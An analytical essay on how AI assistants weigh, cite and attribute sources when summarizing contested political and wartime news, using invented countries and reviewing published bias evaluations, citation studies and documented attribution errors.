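The psychologist Derek Koehler tested the effect of false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one. In experiments he published in 2016, all participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues that divided them. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

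The pair of quotations swayed the participants who read the comments, even though they also had the full count and could have used it to correct their impression. A summary that reports the crater evidence properly and then adds a quotation from each ministry "for balance" could still mislead readers in the same way. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found something similar in 2013 with news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Readers of an article that presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts disagreed.

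Both studies concern questions on which experts have a view. In a war, few people have examined any particular crater, so the size of the effect could be different, though it would be surprising if the effect vanished.

### The rules companies give their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under one of its defaults, which users can change, the model should assume an objective point of view. In the 2025 versions, this means describing significant views fairly, especially those supported by reliable sources, explaining how much support each view has, and giving each attention in proportion to that support. This is very close to Wikipedia's principle of due weight, and it would rule out treating the two accounts of the hospital equally.

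Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to lean toward "balanced information on political questions" and to stay accurate on politically sensitive topics. Claude should try to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. It should match its confidence to the evidence, even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. The constitution also forbids creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis. This seems to rule out reporting only that two governments deny an event when the model has read about physical evidence of it, such as a crater. The constitution calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

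The rule works much better if "consensus" means agreement among people who have examined the evidence and have no stake in the answer. If Ulvania's denial were enough to show that there is no consensus, any government could get a balanced summary by denying everything.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. That is a reasonable aim for questions about values, but it is harder to reconcile with accuracy on questions of fact. When one party's supporters mostly reject a well-supported fact, a model that states it will sound like the other party.

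Other developers have published less detailed rules. Google says its Gemini app should offer a range of views on contested topics unless the user requests a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

In July 2025, xAI's published prompt told Grok to find sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without telling the user about this assumption. Looking for all parties' accounts is sensible, but the assumption is a poor rule because it treats an outlet that corrects its mistakes the same as one that never does, and it leaves out governments and lobbyists. Hiding the assumption also prevents readers from objecting to it.

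Companies that build products on these models can change some defaults. Claude's constitution allows them to turn off balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice. Someone who reads a summary in another company's product may therefore not get the default behavior the developer describes.

### How companies measure political bias

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic health care policy and one about Republican health care policy. A second model then judges whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as a failure. The second model also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

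The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 92% of the pairs it checked, which is some evidence that the main grader did not favor Claude models. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

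Graders can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Meta had reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated topics, whereas Anthropic recorded a refusal rate of 9%. The companies used different prompts, so both figures may be right, but a buyer who saw only one would get a poor idea of the model.

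Claude's scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports that three outside organizations were helping with a broader review of how its models handle political conversations. By October the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models had all scored 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site also ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. That result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to confirm the 99% score, since even 36 passes out of 36 are compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

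OpenAI's own evaluation, published in October 2025, put about 500 questions on 100 topics to its models, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

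OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The share among political responses would be higher, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### What the tests miss about sources

Neither company tested how its models choose or describe sources. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems retrieve and select sources. Anthropic's test scored single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't assess international disputes. A model could score 99% on that test and still describe sources unevenly, for example by calling Ulvania's institute "government-funded" and Dorrin's "independent".

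The paired-prompt test also doesn't check the answers against the facts. Someone might ask a model to evaluate the evidence that Ulvania shelled the hospital, and then the evidence that Dorrin did. If the evidence points mostly to Ulvania, a good model would present a much stronger case for the first claim, and a grader looking for similar strength of evidence might mark it down. This matters less for requests such as "write a persuasive essay", where the user knowingly asks for the best case for one side.

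Testers could plant known errors in the paired articles from the proposed sycophancy test, then check whether summaries flag the errors equally often on both sides. They would also need some pairs in which one government is right and the other wrong, so that a model couldn't pass by always treating the two as equally accurate.

### The American government's "unbiased AI" principles

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires language models bought by U.S. federal agencies to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas".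 Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors must supply model documentation, acceptable-use rules, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing material such as system prompts and evaluations, and doesn't require them to hand over the model.

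The truth-seeking principle would suit a summarizer well. The neutrality principle is harder to apply, partly because the order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which comes from one side of American politics. Neither principle defines bias in a dispute between countries. The buyer may be a party to such a dispute, since American officials would use these models to summarize articles about wars the United States is fighting.

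The order applies only to government purchases, but changes that companies make for agencies will probably also reach ordinary products, as Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* notes. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's November test in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that a line in Claude's training about respecting traditional values shows the company adapting to current political demands. Anthropic says it has trained on traits of this kind since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. Politics may still have influenced when Anthropic published the test, but the test is public, so critics can run it and object to particular prompts.

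### Why models cite left-leaning outlets more often

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, did test how models choose sources. They took 1,340 news events from 2024 from the ratings company AllSides, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. GPT-4o wrote a question for each event that both articles could answer. Five models then answered the questions with citations, and saw each pair of articles in both orders. The researchers calculated

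citation preference = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

A score of zero means a model cites both sides equally. The table also gives the share of citations that went to the left-leaning article, and how often each model could identify an article's lean from its text or from the outlet's name. Random guessing would identify the lean correctly half the time.

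| Model | Citation preference | Left-leaning share of citations | Lean identified from text | Lean identified from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8% | 53.4% | 58.3% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 54.6% | 63.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 92.9% |

All five models leaned modestly left. Human judges nearly always found the two articles equally relevant in a sample of the pairs, so relevance doesn't explain the lean. Six conventional search methods, which rank articles by how well they match the question, scored between −2.8% and 1.6% on the same material.

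When Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names, most of the preference disappeared, though a slight lean to the left remained. When they swapped the names, so that a *National Review* article was labeled *Vox* and vice versa, the preference almost completely reversed to follow the names. Telling the models to be unbiased made the lean stronger in nearly every case, even when the instruction asked the model to analyze each article's possible bias first.

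Dai and colleagues call this political bias. If so, the models learned to prefer left-leaning newspapers as they might learn to prefer one side's slogans. But an outlet's name also carries information about its reliability, and experts rate some prominent left-leaning outlets as more reliable than some prominent right-leaning ones. A model that weighed outlets only by reliability could therefore lean left by accident.

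A model with no political preference can produce an effect of this size. Suppose the left-leaning outlet is more reliable in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and a model cites one article per pair, picking the more reliable outlet 60% of the time. It will cite the left-leaning outlet in 420 of those 700 pairs and in 120 of the other 300, for a total of 540 citations to the left and 460 to the right. Its citation preference is 8%, about the same as GPT-4o's.

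Swapping the names can't tell these explanations apart, because a political preference and a reliability judgment would both follow the name. The 300 pairs in which the right-leaning outlet is more reliable could. A model that judges reliability should favor the right-leaning outlet there, and a model that favors the left should keep citing the left. With enough pairs, researchers could estimate both influences at once:

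citation preference = a + b × difference in reliability + c × difference in political lean

If c is close to zero, the lean comes from reliability. If b is close to zero, it comes from politics or something correlated with politics, such as fame. The reliability scores should come from a record of claims that turned out true or false, since experts' ratings may have a lean of their own.

Existing evidence suggests reliability is at most part of the explanation. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models barely use the information they have about a news site's reliability and respond about twice as much to its popularity. Yang and Menczer found that most models rate outlets popular with Democrats more generously than experts do, so even a model that weighted outlets by its own reliability ratings would probably end up somewhat too far left. Neither study used Dai and colleagues' articles,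 so how much reliability explains is still unknown.

Dai and colleagues advise against hiding outlets' names, because the names help models avoid unreliable sites. They also point out that a publisher could exploit the preference by putting right-leaning articles under a name that models associate with the left. Their data cover American outlets in English and only two political categories, so we can infer little from them about how a model would choose between a Turkish newspaper and a Greek one.

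### Equal standards and unequal trust

The reliability reading of the citation results depends on an argument that matters just as much for governments and armies:

1. An assistant should judge every source by the same standards, whichever side it is on.
2. Judged by those standards, some sources have better records than others.
3. A source with a better record deserves more trust on claims of the same kind.

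So an assistant that applies equal standards will trust some sources more than others.

The assistant should hold outlets in poor and rich countries to the same standards, because a reader who wants to know what happened at the hospital needs to know how often an outlet is right, whoever is to blame for its errors. This may seem unfair if Dorrin can't afford newspapers with fact-checkers, since its outlets will do worse for reasons that aren't their fault. That may be a good reason to support journalism in Dorrin, but it doesn't make the outlets' reports more accurate. If nobody has checked a small paper, the assistant should treat its record as unknown rather than bad.

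Someone could also accept equal standards but doubt the records. Most prominent outlet ratings carry Western assumptions about how a newspaper should work. A state agency will lose points for its ownership even when it reports a flood correctly. If Western journalists and satellite companies also do most of the checking, their blind spots will affect the record itself.

This objection weakens any argument that relies on a single rating, but a source's record doesn't have to depend on Western opinion. Researchers can count claims that the source later abandoned, such as when an army denies losing a ship and then holds funerals for the crew. They can also count claims that both governments eventually agreed on, such as the names on a list of exchanged prisoners. No rater from a third country has to decide who was right in those cases. This method makes a government that never admits anything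 look more accurate than it is, so researchers would need to combine it with physical evidence and include investigators from countries with different loyalties.

### When friendly governments escape scrutiny

Records of exposed falsehoods can also mislead because people check unfriendly governments more often. Suppose Dorrin's and Ulvania's armies each make 100 claims, 20 of them false. Fact-checkers in countries friendly to Ulvania examine 80 of Dorrin's claims and 20 of Ulvania's. If they pick at random, they will find about 16 false claims from Dorrin and 4 from Ulvania. Anyone who counts exposed falsehoods will think Dorrin's army is four times as dishonest, though both armies made the same number of false claims.

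Dividing by the number of claims checked fixes this, because 16 of 80 and 4 of 20 are both 20%. But fact-checkers seldom pick claims at random. They check the ones that seem suspicious, and a checker who trusts Ulvania will suspect fewer of its claims. A fair record therefore needs a random sample of each government's claims, drawn before anyone knows which ones look doubtful.

Friendly governments make false claims too. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said that it had hit an imminent threat from Islamic State, and the country's top general called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks later, after journalists had investigated. An assistant that applied equal standards would have treated the first statement as an interested party's account of its own attack, as it would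 a statement from the Russian or Iranian government. It would also have given some credit for the admission, since when a free press pushes a government to correct itself, the government's accounts of older events are easier to trust than its accounts of recent ones.

The list of sources can be biased, as well as the checking. A model that used FDD's list of state-aligned media, which leaves out Israel and Ukraine, would apply the standard to only some of the governments at war. Unequal scrutiny of friendly governments is a strong objection to how people compile records, but not to equal standards, because the complaint is that nobody applied them equally.

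### One judgment for millions of readers

Even a good record will sometimes mislead, and a widely used model repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks. On Election Day in 2026, about 10% of American conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have few other sources to compare with the answer in those contests.

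If 1,000 newspaper editors each have a 10% chance of wrongly trusting a particular ministry, and they judge independently, about 100 papers will mislead their readers and the other 900 will contradict them. If those readers all relied instead on one model with a 5% chance of the same mistake, half as many would be misled on average, but there would be a 5% chance of misleading them all, with no rival paper to reveal the error. In practice, editors copy one another and people use several assistants, so the contrast is less sharp. But Yang and Menczer found that models tend to rate outlets similarly, so a second assistant is not much of a safeguard.

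Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution recommends thinking of a response as a policy for everyone who might send the same message.

Treating every source alike also affects every reader. If a model gives the two accounts of the hospital equal weight, it leaves every reader at 50% when the evidence supports 92%. Equal and unequal trust both risk concentrated error, so that risk isn't a reason to choose one over the other. It calls for stating no more confidence than the evidence supports, giving the evidence behind a judgment so that readers can disagree with it, and letting outsiders inspect the records a model relies on. If somebody notices an error, a developer can also correct a single model faster than anyone could correct 1,000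 editors.

### Exchanging the countries' names

A swap test checks whether a model really applies the same standards. A tester writes an article about the hospital, with the crater, the fragments and both denials, and asks the model how likely it is that Ulvania fired the shell. The tester then exchanges "Dorrin" and "Ulvania" everywhere, including in the names of ministries and outlets, and asks in a new conversation about Dorrin instead:

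swap gap = P(Ulvania fired, original article) − P(Dorrin fired, article with the names exchanged)

If the two countries are invented, swapping their names should not change the model's answer, apart from random variation. If the model answers 0.9 before the swap and 0.6 after it, something about the names has changed its answer by 30 percentage points.

Real countries are more interesting because models have learned a great deal about them. Chupilkin's experiment on policies with different backers and Germani and Spitale's on authors' nationalities both found that a name alone can change a model's rating. A swap test with real countries would show whether a name also changes how a model assesses factual claims. Where physical evidence nearly settles a claim, the swap should make little difference, whichever countries are involved.

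When the only evidence for a claim is a government's word, a model can legitimately believe one government more than another. Suppose that on past claims of this kind, one army's statements have a likelihood ratio of 3 and the other's have a ratio of 1.5. A model that starts at even odds should believe the first army with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.60. A gap of 15 percentage points would then reflect their records, but a gap of 40 points would need another explanation, most obviously prejudice.

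Real names can distort the test. If a tester swaps Russia and Ukraine in a report about a famous attack, the model may recognize the event and answer from memory. The swapped version may also be implausible for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, it may describe a country shelling a town hundreds of miles beyond the range of its guns. Testers can avoid the first problem by inventing both the incidents and the towns, and reduce the second by choosing countries with similar weapons and an active border dispute.

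A model that answered "50%" to every question would have a swap gap of zero. Testers should therefore include incidents where the evidence clearly identifies one army and score the model on whether it names that army both before and after the swap.

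## How a summary should report its sources

A model that has weighed its sources correctly still has to convey its judgments in the summary. Suppose it concludes that the dam article's 40% figure is probably about right, that the article's account of the failed harvest is one-sided, and that its case for sanctions is a matter of opinion. A summary could leave all of this out, and readers are likely to follow its wording. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people in which those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw search results without one.

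### Five policies

An assistant can exclude a source, discount it silently, label it, attribute each claim to it, or check the claim and report the result. The table shows how an assistant might treat the 40% figure under each policy.

| Policy | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Exclude the source | Nothing from the article |
| Discount it silently | "The dam may have reduced the river's flow." |
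| Label it | "The dam cut the river's flow by 40%. (Source: government-funded institute)" |
| Attribute each claim | "The author says that the dam cut the river's flow by 40%." |
| Check the claim and report the result | "The river authority's gauges also show a 40% fall." |

A model can reasonably exclude a site that hides its links to a state, but the reader can't tell that anything is missing. If the model excluded the dam article, someone who pasted it in and asked for a summary wouldn't get one.

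Silently discounting a source is roughly what a well-informed reader does in their head, and it keeps answers short, but nobody can inspect the discount. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers to real search queries with the pages those answers cited. The answers under-used the social media and forum pages among their citations, by as much as 22 percentage points. Those pages may have deserved it, but a reader who sees five links can't tell that one of them was hardly used. The reason for a discount can also be a bad one, such as the influence of outlets' names that Dai and colleagues measured.

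*From Tool to Teacher* (2026) points out that search labels such as "Highly Cited" rarely come with an explanation of their origin or meaning, so users have to work these out alone. The label "government-funded institute" has the same problem. A summary would use it whether the institute published a gauge reading, a theory about the harvest or a demand for sanctions, although the funding is a much better reason to question the theory than the reading.

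An attributed statement stays true even when the claim it reports is false, and attribution also shows which side holds which position. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the EBU and the BBC, includes an answer from Perplexity about why Ukraine can't join NATO. The answer included the claims that a country can't join during a war and that possible membership was a reason for the invasion, without making clear that opposing sides hold these positions. But attribution leaves the reader to judge the claims, even when the assistant has seen the river authority's readings.

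Checking the claim is most useful to the reader, but it is slow and often impossible in a war. A wrong verdict can also do harm, because readers take verdicts seriously. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people rated news headlines that carried verdicts from ChatGPT, ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Their ratings followed the verdicts closely, though their politics affected how closely. An assistant also shouldn't treat an empty search as evidence that a claim is false. The toolkit describes a case in which Perplexity found no coverage of Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian news site, and answered that, according to the site, he hadn't made one.

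When asked to "summarize this article", the assistant should rely mainly on attribution. It should also describe the author's interest once, and give the result of any check in a separate sentence so that the reader can tell it from the article's contents. When asked "what happened?", the assistant should check what it can, attribute what it can't, and leave out sources that add nothing to better ones. It can discount sources without saying so when deciding which pages to read and how much space to give them, as editors do, and asking it to rate its sources may help a little at that stage. But if doubt about a source changes how confident a sentence sounds, the assistant should tell the reader why.

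### The dam article in three versions

Suppose a user pastes in the whole dam article and asks for a summary. The assistant searches and finds the institute's annual report, which names Dorrin's government as the funder. It also finds satellite records of a very dry summer and a statement from Ulvania that blames the drought. It finds no gauge readings beyond the three that the article cites. A naive summary might read:

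> Ulvania's dam has cut the Sarn's flow into Dorrin by 40% and destroyed the country's harvest. Other countries should respond with sanctions.

An assistant that had learned to worry about propaganda might write this instead:

> The Sarn Basin Institute, which Dorrin's government funds, has published a one-sided attack on Ulvania's dam. That funding gives the institute a clear interest in blaming Ulvania, so readers should treat its claims with caution.

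A better summary would be:

> In an opinion article in the *Meridian*, a senior fellow at the Sarn Basin Institute, which Dorrin's government funds, calls for sanctions against Ulvania. Citing three gauges, he says Ulvania's dam has cut the Sarn's flow into Dorrin by 40%, and he blames the dam for Dorrin's failed harvest. Ulvania blames drought, and satellite records show a very dry summer. The article mentions neither the drought nor the funding.

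The naive version presents everything the fellow wrote as the assistant's own statements, including the advice to impose sanctions. The suspicious version mentions the funding twice but omits the 40%, the harvest and the sanctions, so readers can't use it to check or answer the article. It also wrongly names the institute as the article's publisher instead of the *Meridian*.

The better version names the funder before the claims, an order that modest evidence on the sleeper effect supports. Giving the title "senior fellow" without the funder would be accurate but not very useful. In a real case from the toolkit, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

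The call for sanctions comes in the first sentence so that the reader knows the article's purpose, and "calls for" attributes the recommendation to the author. "Says" is deliberately neutral, since "claims" would hint that he is wrong about the 40% and "reveals" that he is right. Mentioning the three gauges shows what the figure is based on without accusing him of cherry-picking them.

The summary has to do more than attribute the claim about the harvest, because a reader who sees only "he blames the dam" may not realize that anyone disagrees. So it also gives Ulvania's explanation, followed by some evidence that neither government produced. It doesn't conclude that the drought was to blame, since a dry summer and a dam can both ruin a harvest. A strict test of faithfulness would exclude the funding and the drought, but the summary can include them honestly because its last sentence tells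 the user which facts came from outside the article.

If the user had asked "What happened to the Sarn?", the same material would give a different answer:

> The Sarn's flow into Dorrin seems to have fallen since Ulvania built its dam, but the only figure available, 40%, comes from an institute that Dorrin's government funds. Dorrin's harvest failed after a very dry summer, and there seems to be no independent estimate of how much damage the dam did.

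The summary leaves out the senior fellow, the *Meridian* and the sanctions because the user didn't ask about them. It names the funder because the answer still depends on the institute's figure.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the *Meridian* had run the story on its news page, with a reporter's byline and quotations from the fellow. The summary could then no longer say "in an opinion article". If the reporter got the readings from the river authority, the summary could say that the *Meridian* reports a 40% fall. If the reporter only quoted the fellow, the summary should still attribute the figure to him and name his funder. In both cases, it should attribute the call for sanctions to him, not the newspaper. Assistants attribute claims carelessly. The toolkit describes Perplexity writing "According to RTBF" about articles that RTBF, the Belgian broadcaster, had taken almost entirely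 from news agencies.

Now suppose the article is back on the opinion page, but the annual report shows that no government funds the institute. The summary loses the clause about Dorrin's government and the last few words about the funding. Everything else stays, because the 40% still rests on three gauges, Ulvania still disputes the cause, and the author still wants sanctions. The assistant shouldn't replace the deleted words with "independent", because the institute may have other interests that the annual report doesn't show.

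Finally, suppose Dorrin does fund the institute, but monitors from a third country publish readings from all ten gauges, and these also show a 40% fall. The summary should say so, and the funding then hardly matters to that number. But the monitors have confirmed only the fall, not the fellow's claim that the dam cut the flow by 40%, because in a very dry summer the river would have dropped somewhat without a dam. Readings from both above and below the reservoir could separate the two causes. Until somebody publishes them, the summary can report the fall as confirmed but should present the dam's share of it, like the harvest, as the author's opinion.

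### How well models handle attribution

The toolkit sets four standards for an answer about the news: it should be accurate, give enough context, separate opinion from fact, and identify its sources and their affiliations clearly and correctly. It then sorts the faults that journalists found in more than 3,000 answers into 38 types. One type is the invented cause, as when Copilot implied, without evidence, that Musk left his post as Donald Trump's adviser because of the reaction to the alleged salute.

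Another type of mistake is omitting a detail that changes what a number means. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analyzed in 2024, or about 11%. According to its source, only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, so the meaningful figure was 25 of 29, or 86%. A summary that gave the fellow's 40% without mentioning his three gauges would make a similar mistake.

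To attribute a claim, a model must first recognize that it came from a source. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) tested this ability in 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Trained students at Santa Clara University had marked 645 sourced statements in 43 American news stories. The models received the same definitions as the students and had to find the statements, identify each source and record why the reporter had included that source.

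| What the model had to find | Accuracy, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| The sourced statement | 62% to 84% |
| The type of source, such as a named person or a document | 88% to 93% |
| The source's name | 80% to 90% |
| The source's title | 80% to 89% |
| Why the reporter included the source | 28% to 56% |

The models usually handled "said", "according to" and quotation marks correctly. But GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all missed a sentence in which "several of them said" they were confused by some arrests. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 also did not record that a *New York Times* story about a complaint by OpenAI's Sam Altman was based on an email the newspaper had seen.

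The low scores for why a source appears are the most worrying of these for summaries of advocacy. A model may reliably copy "senior fellow" but drop the phrase that explains how he knows the river's level, which readers usually need to judge him. The benchmark is only indirect evidence, though, because a model might keep an attribution in a summary even if it would fail to list it in an annotation task. Vincent and colleagues also tested only models no newer than GPT-5, with reasoning switched off.

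Models often leave out the source of a claim even when they have it. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) examined how AI models use Canadian journalism and found that 52% of answers linked to a Canadian page but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the prompt asked for the outlet's name, the share that named a source rose to between 74% and 97%. A developer could probably fix much of this with one line of instructions.

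Answers that draw on a web search also tend to use fewer words like "perhaps". When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a search tool, such words became 40% rarer, and in Google's AI summaries they were 60% rarer than in GPT-4o mini's answers without search. Words of certainty also became rarer, by roughly 30% and 50%, so the change may reflect plainer wording more than overconfidence. A model should also drop some hedges once it has found good evidence. But the accuracy of a summary of advocacy often depends on keeping a "may" that the author chose deliberately. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), which tested 27 summarization systems, found that several large models put more framing into news summaries than human writers did.

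### Altered quotations

Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exactly what somebody said. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 American political topics. For each article, a model received ten invented interview statements attributed to named people and had to quote them without distorting their meaning. In 33% to 38% of the quotations, depending on the model, the speaker ended up on the opposite political side. DeepSeek's model had the most lopsided reversals, two-thirds of which turned a right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one.

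A summarizer almost certainly reverses far fewer quotations than that. The prompt in this experiment described the models as journalists who had no duty to be neutral and could take any position, which is close to inviting them to slant the story. The models were also older, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o did the scoring. Its scores matched those of two human judges almost perfectly, but Yoo and Shin checked this on only 150 articles, all about immigration and all written by one model. Still, every model produced distortions even though the prompt explicitly forbade them.

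The toolkit shows that ordinary assistants alter quotations too. In an answer about Turkey, Perplexity quoted a statement that "EU membership criteria remain unmet", without naming the speaker. The European Parliament had actually said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". A simple program can catch this error by searching the source for the exact quotation, but it wouldn't catch an accurate quotation attributed to the wrong person. For example, when Ukraine's economy minister called a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", ChatGPT attributed the words to Zelensky. For most summaries of advocacy, it is safest to paraphrase and to quote only where the author's exact words are in dispute.

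### Where a caveat belongs

In the test of false narratives in which chatbots mostly did well, NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report by the French magazine *Le Point* and described the magazine's supposed findings. *Le Point* had published no such report. Someone had made a video imitating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it.

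Meta AI's answer did include a caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation from France or Ukraine. The caveat appeared in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse an answer that makes people scroll past the disinformation to reach them.

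The attribution was the more serious error, because it gave an anonymous video the reputation of a well-known magazine. Moving the caveat to the top would not have fixed this, since "*Le Point* reports this, but officials haven't confirmed it" still describes a real scoop that awaits confirmation. Before naming an outlet as the source, an assistant should find the article on the outlet's own site. If it can't, it can open with "A video that carries *Le Point*'s name makes this claim, but the magazine's site has no such report." That sentence is accurate even if the assistant doesn't yet know that the video is fake.

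A caveat belongs in the first sentence if it could change the reader's answer to the question, and beside a specific claim if it limits only that claim, as "citing three gauges" does in the dam summary. A list of caveats at the end should contain only points that a reader could miss without being misled. In the same test, ChatGPT placed a caveat well in its response about the false story of a Taiwanese petition. It said that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data, which gives the reader the doubt and the reason for it together.

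### What readers notice

Links alone do little to make readers check sources. A Pew Research Center study, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summaries in just 1% of visits. But links do seem to reassure people. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), which observed 20 people using Copilot, also found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy, and that participants felt no need to open them.

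Displaying sources more prominently gets people to look at them, but rarely to open them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 Americans to question a chatbot about a disputed policy and then write a short essay. When the title, site and an excerpt of each source stayed visible below or beside the answer, participants moved the pointer over the sources about 25 times on average, compared with four or five times when these details were hidden. In every version, they clicked on fewer than one source each. Participants' agreement with the claim they were researching also shifted more when sources appeared in a sidebar than when no sources were visible. Displaying sources may therefore work partly as persuasion, though this was one result among many and needs to be replicated.

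A few words about sources in the answer might influence readers more than a link, but the effect is probably modest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some saw source icons, some saw a confidence rating, and some saw icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with high-confidence signals scored 3.77 and those with low-confidence signals scored 3.62. Differences between the types of signal were also small.

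None of these experiments tested a phrase like "which Dorrin's government funds" in a summary of a political article. A researcher could show readers the better dam summary with and without that clause, then ask how strongly they believe the 40% figure and the claim that the dam ruined the harvest. In the version where independent monitors confirm the figure, the clause should make readers doubt the harvest claim more and leave their belief in the figure almost unchanged. If it lowered both equally, readers would be using it to discount the whole article.

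### Clutter, stigma and mistakes about funding

Disclosure need not make a short answer much longer. A single sentence can include the essentials: "A fellow at a Dorrin-funded institute says that Ulvania's dam cut the Sarn's flow by 40% and ruined Dorrin's harvest, and he calls for sanctions." That is 25 words, three more than the naive summary. The better dam summary is about three times as long as the naive one, which matters on a phone or a smart speaker, but most of the extra length comes from the drought and the details of the article.

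Disclosing everything clutters a summary. The toolkit criticizes Perplexity for attaching 19 links to an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar and referring to only three of them. An assistant needs to mention a source's interest in a claim only when that interest could reasonably change what a reader believes. For example, it doesn't need to say who owns the newspaper that reported a football result.

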